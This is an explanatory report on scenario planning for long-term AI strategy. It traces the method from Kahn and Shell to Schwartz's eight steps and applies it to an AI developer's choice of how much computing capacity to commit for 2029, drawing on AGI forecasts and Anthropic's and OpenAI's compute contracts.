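# Decision-centred scenario planning for long-term AI strategy

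## What scenario planning is and how it differs from forecasting

Scenario planning is a method for making long-term decisions when nobody can predict the future with much confidence. Planners write a few contrasting accounts of how the world might develop, then work out how each of their options would turn out in each one. Armed forces, governments and companies have adopted it since the 1950s, mainly for decisions that take years to show results and are very hard to reverse. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to improve strategy "without trying to predict the future".

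In scenario planning, a scenario is a coherent account of one way the world outside the planner's control could develop. Planners use it to test options rather than to predict what will happen. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely something is to happen, which people can later check against events. People often confuse the two, and many corporate "scenarios" are a single forecast with a high case and a low case added.

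### One question, asked by a forecaster and by a planner

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many rival definitions. A workable one is AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, uses nearly the same wording. A forecaster estimates when AGI will arrive, giving either a single year or probabilities spread over several years, and in time people can check the estimate.

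A company that develops AI might have to decide today how much compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems) to secure for 2029. It could sign a large contract, a small contract, or a small contract with a paid option to take more later. Its planners ask how each plan would hold up if AGI arrives early, late or never. If AGI comes in 2028, the small contract may leave the company with too little compute to serve its customers. If AGI is decades off, the large contract may leave it paying for idle data centres, though ordinary AI products could still use some of them. The third plan adds a fee in every case but avoids the worst of either outcome.

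Planners compare plans, and can sometimes choose one without settling when AGI will arrive. One person who expects AGI in 2030 and another who expects it in 2050 may still agree to sign the third contract. But planners may still need a forecast. If the large contract were by far the best under early arrival and ruinous otherwise, the choice would depend on how likely early arrival is, and the company would have to estimate that probability or gamble. Even then, the company would have learned from the exercise which forecast is worth getting.

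### From Kahn to Shell to Schwartz

The method has military origins. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, developed an early form of it when RAND and the US armed forces were first using scenarios. Pierre Wack, an economist at the French arm of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, knew Kahn's approach and wanted to try it on a business. Wack usually gets the credit for the work that followed, although *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001) also credits his colleague Ted Newland.

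From 1965, Shell's planners forecast the whole chain from oil well to petrol station six years ahead, assuming that existing trends would continue. Staff who then looked ahead to 2000 concluded that the market would shift from favouring buyers to favouring sellers and that oil prices would change abruptly, which the six-year forecasts did not help Shell anticipate.

In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes the attempts to do better. The first trial, in France, combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether the government would open its protected oil market. Wack judged the resulting four scenarios to be of little help, because the uncertainties were obvious and the strategies they suggested were simplistic and contradicted one another. The first set for the whole group, in 1971, covered a reasonable range of futures but gave top management nothing to act on.

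Wack's team then worked out what the government of each oil-producing country would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink in the second half of the 1970s, so Iran would gain by charging more and perhaps pumping less. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, which gave it a reason to leave oil in the ground. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the money. Meanwhile, the industrial countries' need for imported oil was growing faster each year. By 1973 the team had concluded that oil prices would rise sharply whatever else happened.

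In scenario planning, what Wack called a "predetermined element" is a force whose course over the planning period is largely fixed, so it appears in every scenario. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain also knows that something extraordinary will happen downstream at Rishikesh within two days, and at Benares some days after that.

In September 1972, the team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios. In three of them, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when the producers' price agreement was due for renegotiation. In the other three, supply met demand, and the team included these largely to show how much that would require. One of them depended on three conditions the team nicknamed miracles: huge oil finds in every region at once, producers content to run down their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident that would require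 spare capacity.

The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, with the Arab oil embargo. The team had foreseen the direction of events and the reasons for it, but had expected the disruption about two years later than it came. Wack writes that even in 1973 nobody on the team knew how soon it would come, how high prices would go or how the various players would react. The warning also persuaded fewer people than the popular account suggests. In the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on it, and only the embargo convinced the last doubters.

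This is the team leader's own account, written twelve years later. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the Shell scenarios, proposes that the company also used them to respond to what OPEC (the oil exporters' organisation) and the Club of Rome (a group that warned of limits to growth) were saying about oil. According to a history of the practice in the Harvard Business Review (2013), scenario planning at Shell was never really about predicting the future. The 1973 scenarios fit that description only loosely, because Wack's team was certain that the price would rise and left open only when and how. Much of Shell's success therefore came from a good conditional forecast, based on producers' interests instead of past trends.

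In case it had predicted the break too early, the team wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the break came five or fifteen years late. It used them to measure Shell's "regret" if its preparations proved unnecessary. Planners now define an option's regret in a scenario as the gap between its result and the best result any option achieves in that scenario.

Peter Schwartz succeeded Wack at Shell and later helped to found the Global Business Network, a consultancy that spread the method well beyond the oil industry. *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, a network publication by van der Heijden, treats scenarios as a way to develop and test strategy. The most widely used procedure comes from the appendix to Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View* and has eight steps, which the management-training site Mind Tools summarises in their original order. The steps are listed below in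 the terms planners need for the compute decision.

1. State the focal decision, which is the specific choice, with its options and deadline, that the scenarios have to inform.
2. List the local factors that will make the choice succeed or fail, such as customers, suppliers and competitors.
3. List the driving forces behind those factors, meaning the trends or factors outside the planner's control that change how well the options turn out.
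4. Rank factors and forces by importance and by uncertainty, which separates the predetermined elements from the critical uncertainties, the two or three forces that matter greatly and whose course is very uncertain.
5. Choose the scenario logics by turning each critical uncertainty into an axis, a line between two contrasting but plausible outcomes, and picking a few combinations whose differences matter to the decision.
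6. Write each combination up as a story in which every important factor and force has some part.
7. Go back to the focal decision and work out the implications, looking for a robust option, one that does acceptably well in all the scenarios though it may be best in none.
8. Choose indicators, or signposts, which are observable measures that show which scenario events are moving towards.

In the last step, some planners also set a trigger, which is a signpost value at which they will take a specified action or reconsider the decision.

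FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a guide for workshop leaders, recommends two axes in most cases, which gives four scenarios, and suggests that a group can finish the process in a day or even half a day. It acknowledges that the results tend to be useful caricatures of the present more than radically imaginative futures. Wack's French trial used such a two-by-two grid and failed because the axes were the first two that came to mind. The grid is easy to draw, but its value depends on the work in steps two to four, which took Shell's planners several years and a country-by-country study to do properly.

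### Why planners turn to scenarios for AI

A company buying compute for 2029 would plan around a forecast of AGI if a reliable one existed. Sarma's team at RAND reviewed the main methods of forecasting AGI. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. One method is to survey AI researchers, and another is to pool the predictions of many users on websites such as Metaculus. A third uses models to project when enough compute will be available to match some yardstick, typically the human brain. The best known of these models gave a median of about 2050 when it appeared in 2020, but analysts who reran such models with newer trends got about 2030.

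The surveys and the pooled predictions have moved in the same direction. The table compares the review's figures with two newer sets of answers. The first is from the latest survey of researchers by the research group AI Impacts, taken in December 2024 but published only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports its results. The second is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the answers of a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record on geopolitical questions.

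| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Median date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Portfolio |
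| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 | Portfolio |
| Metaculus users, 2020 | The site's own, fairly low, bar for AGI | about 2070 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | The same | about 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
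| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition | Forecasting Research Institute |

Within each group, the predicted dates have moved closer to the present. Sarma and colleagues take the agreement between methods as a sign that the shift is real, and it probably is. But they also point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same errors. Agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence if they all rely on the same news.

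Forecasts depend more on how the event is defined than on the year the question is asked. In December 2024 the same researchers gave dates 56 years apart for two events that sound alike, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably hold any job. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and measurable change in the economy, which may explain part of the gap. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The distinction matters to a buyer of compute because customers pay for deployed products, not laboratory results.

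The expert panel defined AGI more strictly and precisely than most, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. Together, those answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and about a 20% chance of no AGI this century, so informed people take "no arrival" seriously.

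The heads of the leading laboratories expect AGI much sooner. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AGI could come within two to three years, after saying five to ten years in December 2025. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures and that the leaders define AGI differently. In late November, Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg raised the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, as Inc. Russia reported. Some forecasts have also moved later. Sarma and colleagues record that in late 2025 the lead author of "AI 2027", a detailed story of very fast progress, shifted from about 2027 to about 2030. By November 2026 his group had published an update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), whose title puts an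 "intelligence explosion" in 2027 "After All".

These forecasts have no track record, because AGI has not yet arrived under the definitions most forecasters use. Even its arrival would be little evidence of who had the right probabilities, since it will happen at most once and judging probabilities takes many forecasts. The record of older predictions is discouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failed predictions. The analysis also found, on limited data, a tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the prediction was made.

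It may not even be clear when the event has happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, but chance alone does not easily explain the split. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, makes a related complaint about the annual *State of AI Report*. The report publicly grades its old predictions, and last year's ten received two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its newest list ends with "AGI 2027" but does not define it, so next year's graders will have no criterion for judging that prediction.

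Shorter-range AI forecasts have now been scored, and most underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of them, including his own. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and the score was 94% by September. Respondents to the December 2024 survey in the table, who gave 2042 for machines that outdo people at every task, gave about 2054 for the solution of a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published its system's solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than they expected.

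A planner can fairly conclude that the researchers' dates tend to be too late, but it is less clear by how much. Accuracy on narrow, well-specified questions may not carry over to a broad and disputed one, and Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect so far on national output and employment. Sarma and colleagues accordingly have high confidence in the trends in compute and capital investment and in the general shift towards earlier dates, but low confidence in any specific year.

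Informed opinion on when AGI will arrive runs from "already here" to "not this century". That range includes 2029, but no single date in the table is enough to justify a commitment as large as the company's contract. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to let forecasts shape the scenarios and to ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also give a warning that is especially relevant to step eight. Some credible forecasters put AGI one to four years away, and if they are right, a planner who waits for signposts before acting may have very little time between the signpost and AGI's arrival.

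## Stating the decision: how much computing capacity to commit to

Schwartz's procedure starts from a decision because planners can't describe the whole future and need a rule for what to leave out. They include a force in the scenarios only if it would change how well one of the options turns out. A court ruling on whether AI developers may train on copyrighted books could settle whether a publisher should license its catalogue. For a company buying compute for 2029, the same ruling matters only if it changes how much compute the company can use.

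Planners can also judge their scenarios by whether they help with the decision, a test that Shell's 1971 set failed.

### What a usable question contains

Decision-centred scenario planning needs a narrower question than "What is the future of AI?" Nobody has to answer that question by a particular date, and no answer would commit anybody to anything. Schwartz and Jay Ogilvy, another founder of the Global Business Network, used as their model the question of whether to build a new coal-fired power plant.

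The board of a power company decides whether to build a coal plant and is responsible for the result. It could instead build a gas plant, buy electricity from someone else or wait. It has to decide before the permit or the builder's price expires. The scenarios need to cover decades, because a coal plant takes years to build and must then run for decades to repay its cost. Scenarios that stopped after five years would leave out most of the period in which the plant earns money.

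A compute purchase has the same parts over a shorter timescale. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that a data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve. The contracts then typically run for five to ten years. A planner choosing capacity for 2029 therefore needs scenarios that run at least to the end of 2029, though the payments will continue after that.

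The options need the most care. When the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, pressed Amodei on why Anthropic was not buying far more compute, Amodei took the extreme case of $10 trillion of it starting in mid-2027 and first replied that nobody could produce that much. An amount that no supplier can deliver is not an option, however well it would do in some scenario. Planners can also list too few options. A team that asks the yes-or-no question "Should we buy 6 gigawatts?" may overlook buying 2 gigawatts and reserving another 4.

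A fair objection to starting this way is that a team that begins by asking how many gigawatts to buy has already assumed that the company should buy some, and may never ask whether it should train its own largest models at all. Wack's team foresaw the rise in oil prices by studying the whole market rather than a single investment. The best response is probably to treat the first wording of the question as a draft. If every option does badly in most of the scenarios, the team has asked the wrong question and should go back to step one.

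### Anthropic's choice, from late 2025 to May 2026

Late in 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that AI developers face a "cone of uncertainty" because they have to commit money to data centres one to two years before they know what their sales will be. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* reports that his answer was to buy only what Anthropic could pay for even in the 10th-percentile case, which nine out of ten outcomes would beat. He suggested that some rivals were "YOLOing", or staking everything on optimistic assumptions.

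His rule still depends on a forecast, because somebody has to estimate the 10th percentile. Anthropic's revenue reached $100 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, and was heading for $8 billion to $10 billion in 2025. Three years of roughly tenfold growth provide little evidence for estimating the worst tenth of outcomes. The rule also protects the buyer only against buying too much.

In the February interview, Amodei quantified that mistake. Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year. If it kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and a developer that expected this growth would order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. The developer would have only about $100 billion of revenue to pay for it if the growth came a year late, or about $250 billion if revenue grew fivefold a year instead. Amodei said that even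 with $800 billion of revenue, there was "no hedge on earth" that could save the company.

Anthropic had therefore bought enough capacity for strong growth, but not for growth to continue at a full tenfold a year, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away. Larger companies were spending more freely. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) lists planned capital spending for 2026 of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and as much as $135 billion at Meta. All three have large, profitable businesses outside AI that could absorb the losses from a mistake.

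Patel countered that AI systems may speed up AI research, so the gains from having more compute could compound, and a company that buys $300 billion a year while its competitor buys $1 trillion could fall behind. Amodei granted some gain but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also expected each further dollar of research compute to improve the models by less. Who is right depends on whether a company can recover from a compute shortage. If it can, a cautious company loses some sales. If a research lead compounds, buying too little compute could ruin a company just as buying too much could.

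Unsold capacity also has some value, because the developer can use it for research. Amodei described a hypothetical developer that pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half to serve customers and half to train new models, and earns $150 billion. If demand is lower than expected, more of the compute goes to research, and the company makes a loss but trains stronger models. If demand is higher, the company makes more money but has less compute left for research. The developer chooses the total amount of compute in advance, and customer demand then largely determines how much goes to each use.

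By May demand had far exceeded Anthropic's plans. Amodei told a developer conference that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, wrongly presents this annual rate as growth within the quarter. An 80-fold annual rate means that sales roughly tripled in three months, since tripling four times gives 81. That fits Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, which reports that annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early May. Tenfold growth over a year is about 1.8-fold per quarter, so Anthropic had in effect planned for an increase of about 80% in the quarter and got about 200%.

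Anthropic rationed its service, and some users complained about strict limits or said they were cancelling. Part of their anger was about three software bugs that Anthropic admitted had degraded its coding product for weeks. In April the company had signed for 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity with Google and Broadcom and up to 5 GW with Amazon. But Anthropic said the Google and Broadcom capacity would start to arrive only in 2027, and that Amazon would supply just under 1 GW by the end of 2026. Only an existing data centre could help quickly. In May Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a site in Memphis that Elon Musk's rival AI company had built, and gained more than 300 megawatts (0.3 GW) within the month.

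### What Anthropic has signed

Much more detail came out in the autumn, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed the prospectus that US law requires, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. Reuters had already seen a confidential draft, in which the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which carries the Reuters report, gives the take-or-pay share as about 80%. This is the part that Anthropic either cannot cancel or must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. The deals with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, all take-or-pay, came to about $414 billion, which matches that share. On the Google contract, Anthropic told investors: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

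The table gives the terms of the largest contracts with stated amounts in the October filing, as reported by Tom's Hardware in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion in rent | five-year leases, with capacity arriving from 2026 | only after a default |
| SpaceXAI (Musk's company) | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
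| Google | at least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | the same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | the same, for a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it does not deliver |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | in limited cases, such as missed delivery; Anthropic pays only for capacity it has received |

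The contract with SpaceXAI is the flexible one. It grew out of the emergency rental in May, and Anthropic can end it with three months' notice once the initial periods are over. A right to give capacity back protects the buyer in much the same way as an option to expand, but the buyer pays for the capacity in full until the contract ends.

In the November amendment, Anthropic put its total commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* says the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals without fixed amounts. The 80% share applies to the earlier $518 billion figure and can't be applied to the newer total. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that the early figure and later estimates have different bases.

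Of the $895.4 billion, Anthropic owes about $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and a total of about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Payments after the first year therefore average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030, while revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $68 billion a year. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, and its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, these sums would pay for roughly the first two and a half years of the commitments, even if revenue only covered the company's other costs.

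Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments in return. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of service that Anthropic had not yet delivered, according to Jeremy Kahn's Fortune article *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). The company is trying to move large customers to multi-year deals with minimum payments, which would shift some of the risk to them.

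### The price of being short

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives the best available measure of what too little capacity costs. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion, but spending on compute rose faster, from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts compute at 58% of revenue; it was about 48% the quarter before. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of compute on short-term commitments.

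*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under long contracts. Anthropic did not say how much more. It gave the short-term purchases as the main reason for its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, which followed an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The third quarter also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the expensive compute hurt its margins but did not put the company in danger.

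The shortage continues. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term. But its revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue grows a little under fivefold in a year, close to the slower rate Amodei used in February to show how a buyer could go bankrupt. Anthropic is not facing bankruptcy, partly because it never placed the trillion-dollar order and partly because its revenue grew very fast early in the year. Annualised third-quarter revenue was still well above the roughly $40 billion that tenfold yearly growth from the end of 2025 would have produced by then.

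### OpenAI's earlier and larger commitments

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made the opposite choice. By December 2025 it had announced about $1.4 trillion of commitments, 70 times its annualised revenue of about $20 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments at the time were about $55 billion, or six times its yearly revenue. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's figure leaves out equipment leases and OpenAI's total does not separate binding contracts from plans. OpenAI also expects to share the cost of one project, the $500 billion Stargate programme, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Even so, the gap is too wide for accounting differences to explain.

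OpenAI told investors to expect an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028, about three-quarters of its expected revenue, while Anthropic told them it expected to make a profit that year. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* notes that OpenAI's losses deepened in the same quarter. This does not prove OpenAI wrong, since a company that has built early for demand in 2028 or 2029 should be losing money in 2026. Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position. Its computing commitments of $895.4 billion are nearly two-thirds of OpenAI's 2025 total and about 13 times its own annualised revenue.

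### What one case can show

With hindsight, Anthropic should have bought more compute in 2025, but it is much less clear that it made a bad decision. In February Amodei did not know that sales were about to triple in a quarter, and he had said openly that the company might run short. A sound decision can turn out badly, so this one should be judged by what Anthropic could reasonably have known, which the public record covers only in part.

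The case shows that buying too little computing capacity and buying too much have different kinds of consequences. Anthropic bought too little and faced rationing, more expensive compute and thinner margins, but it kept growing. If a company had bought enough for the full growth curve and demand had arrived a year late, it might no longer exist. But this comparison may understate the harm of buying too little, because quarterly losses don't include the customers who went to a rival or the research Anthropic postponed.

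Anthropic was also lucky to find a willing lessor. Musk was willing to lease Colossus 1 because his company had already moved its own training to a newer site. A developer can rent capacity to cover a shortage only if another company has bought too much or built ahead of need. If AI took off for every developer at once, spare capacity would be hardest to find when they all wanted it.

The evidence is also selective. These details are public because Anthropic did well enough to sell shares, whereas a developer that overbought and failed would have left no such prospectus. Because a prospectus also helps to sell shares, Anthropic had an incentive to describe any planning error in flattering terms, such as "demand exceeds our capacity". Nothing in the record suggests that Anthropic used scenario planning, so the case cannot show whether the method would have done better. About half of the $895.4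 billion falls due after 2030, so it will be years before anyone can judge Anthropic's current commitments.

### The developer's choice in December 2026

The worked example uses an invented developer, large but smaller than Anthropic, whose board faces this question:

> By 31 December 2026, how much compute should the company commit to pay for in 2029, and how much more, if any, should it pay to reserve?

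The decision statement includes only what the board controls. A question such as "Will AGI arrive by 2029?" calls for a forecast, and "How do we stay ahead in 2029?" gives no options to choose from. A government considering the same data centres would have different options and a different idea of a good result.

The deadline is partly a simplification. With a lead time of 12 to 18 months, the board could wait until some time between mid-2027 and the start of 2028 to order capacity for January 2029, but the example assumes that the suppliers' current offers expire at the end of December. Large buyers do sign this early. Anthropic, for example, has already arranged for chips that will arrive between 2028 and 2031.

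The board has three offers.

| Option | Firm commitment | Option to expand | Payment in 2029 if the company needs no more than 2 GW | Payment in 2029 if it uses all it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 GW | none | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| B | 6 GW | none | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| C | 2 GW | 4 GW | $24 billion | $72 billion |

All prices are illustrative. Firm capacity costs $10 billion per GW-year (one gigawatt for one year), and the developer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. Each gigawatt in use earns $20 billion a year. Under option C, the developer pays a fee of $1 billion per GW-year to reserve 4 GW, even if it never uses them. Any reserved capacity it takes up costs a further $12 billion per GW-year. Because the supplier has to hold the capacity ready, the developer must give notice some time before 2029.

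Beyond the first two gigawatts, each firm gigawatt gains the developer $10 billion if customers want it and loses $10 billion if they do not. Each reserved gigawatt gains $7 billion if the developer takes it up and loses $1 billion otherwise.

The cost of firm capacity is at the low end of the real range. Amodei's rough figure was $10 billion to $15 billion per GW-year. An analyst cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez expected the Colossus 1 deal to bring its owner $3 billion to $4 billion a year for about 0.3 GW, or $10 billion to $13 billion per GW-year. The totals in the big contracts don't give a reliable cost per GW-year. Dividing Amazon's $110 billion by ten years and 5 GW gives about $2 billion, which is far too low because the $110 billion is a minimum payment, the 5 GW is a maximum and the capacity arrives in stages.

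A developer that earns $20 billion on compute costing $10 billion makes $2 of revenue per dollar of compute. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic made $0.40 per dollar in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The third-quarter results give about $1.71, and Amodei's sketch of a healthy developer gives $1.50. The example is therefore somewhat generous, and more so than these figures suggest, because Anthropic's best figure comes from a shortage, when demand exceeded the capacity it had bought more than a year earlier. A developer with enough compute for everyone would probably earn less per dollar, and price cuts could reduce that further. At $1.50, a firm gigawatt in use would gain $5 billion instead of $10 billion, and a reserved one only $2 billion.

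The ratio also counts all of a developer's compute, including what it uses for research. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. In the example, a gigawatt is therefore "in use" if the business can support it with the usual mix of training and paid work, and the $20 billion is an average across both.

The option fee has the weakest basis of all the prices, because no developer has published what it pays to reserve compute without buying it, yet it has a large effect on the decision. Judged only by average profit, with a fee of $1 billion, reserving an extra gigawatt is better than either ignoring it or buying it outright when the chance of needing it is between one in eight and three in four. This wide range makes option C look attractive before anyone has written a scenario. With a fee of $4 billion the range disappears, and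 whatever the chance, either buying the gigawatt or ignoring it does at least as well as reserving it. A board with a real offer should enter the actual fee first.

The example omits several other things a real board would have to consider. It covers only 2029, although a contract would run for years afterwards. It gives no value to the research a developer could do with unsold capacity, which makes option B look worse than it should, and it ignores the risk that an unpaid bill could end the company, which makes B look better than it should. It also assumes that the suppliers deliver, but Anthropic has warned investors that some of its partners may fail to raise the money for the chips. The board still has to consider how many gigawatts the company could use in 2029, which depends mostly on forces outside its control.

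## Listing the forces that drive AI development and ranking them

The board's decision depends on how many gigawatts the developer could use profitably in 2029. In steps two to four of Schwartz's procedure, planners list the factors that directly determine that number, trace the forces behind those factors and rank them.

### From the purchase outwards

Whether a gigawatt of capacity is profitable depends directly on paid demand, the price of AI work, the delivery date and financing. The number of gigawatts the developer needs equals the amount of AI work customers will buy in a year, divided by the amount one gigawatt can do in a year. The price of that work determines the revenue. In the example, a gigawatt in use earns $20 billion and costs $10 billion, so it would break even if prices fell by half. Capacity that starts work in July 2029 instead of January earns only half a year's revenue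 that year. Financing determines whether the developer can pay its bills until the revenue arrives, and whether its supplier can afford to finish the building.

Larger forces shape these factors. Growth in capability and adoption drives demand, while algorithmic efficiency changes both the price of AI work and how much of it a gigawatt can support. Chip supply, electricity, local opposition and export controls affect the delivery of capacity, and capital markets finance it. If developers can't keep advanced systems under control, they may have to leave capacity idle regardless of demand.

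A planner can't simply copy such a list from another exercise. The UK government's scenarios for 2030 use five critical uncertainties. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began its AI scenarios with 25 parameters and kept the nine that mattered to policymakers and were reasonably independent of one another. It left out chip shortages and public backlash because they act mainly through other parameters, and the number of weekly users because it mostly follows from them. A compute buyer needs to include all three because they directly affect delivery and sales. The independence test is still useful, because a team that scores both "chip shortage" and "high rental prices" counts the same cause twice.

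### Chip supply

The research group Epoch AI measures the world's AI compute in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. Its researcher Luke Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that sales of new capacity have grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total is roughly the sum of past sales, so if sales keep growing at that pace, growth in the total will slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

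The tightest constraint at present is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. The International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, 2026). La Opinión's *La inteligencia artificial se quedó sin fábrica* (2026) reports estimates ranging from 2027 to 2030 for when supply will return to normal. That range includes the developer's whole planning period.

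A chip shortage matters to the board even if customer demand stays the same. If chips are scarce in 2029, a developer without a contract will pay high prices for capacity or get none. If chips are plentiful, a late buyer will find cheap capacity, and an early buyer will struggle to sublet what it doesn't need.

### Electricity and local opposition

The IEA's central projection is that data centres' annual electricity use will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. Its newer *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, raises the 2030 figure to 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports from the same outlook that the world has about 120 GW of data centres and will add another 120 GW by the end of the decade. These figures cover all data centres,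 including those that do no AI work.

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* adds three cases to its Base Case. Lift-Off has faster AI uptake and fewer bottlenecks, Headwinds has slower uptake and more bottlenecks, and High Efficiency has larger energy savings from hardware and software. The IEA calls these sensitivity cases; in this report's terms, they are variations on a forecast. A compute buyer can take ranges from them but still has to write its own scenarios. The IEA now thinks bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term cases less likely, but it still considers higher demand possible after 2030.

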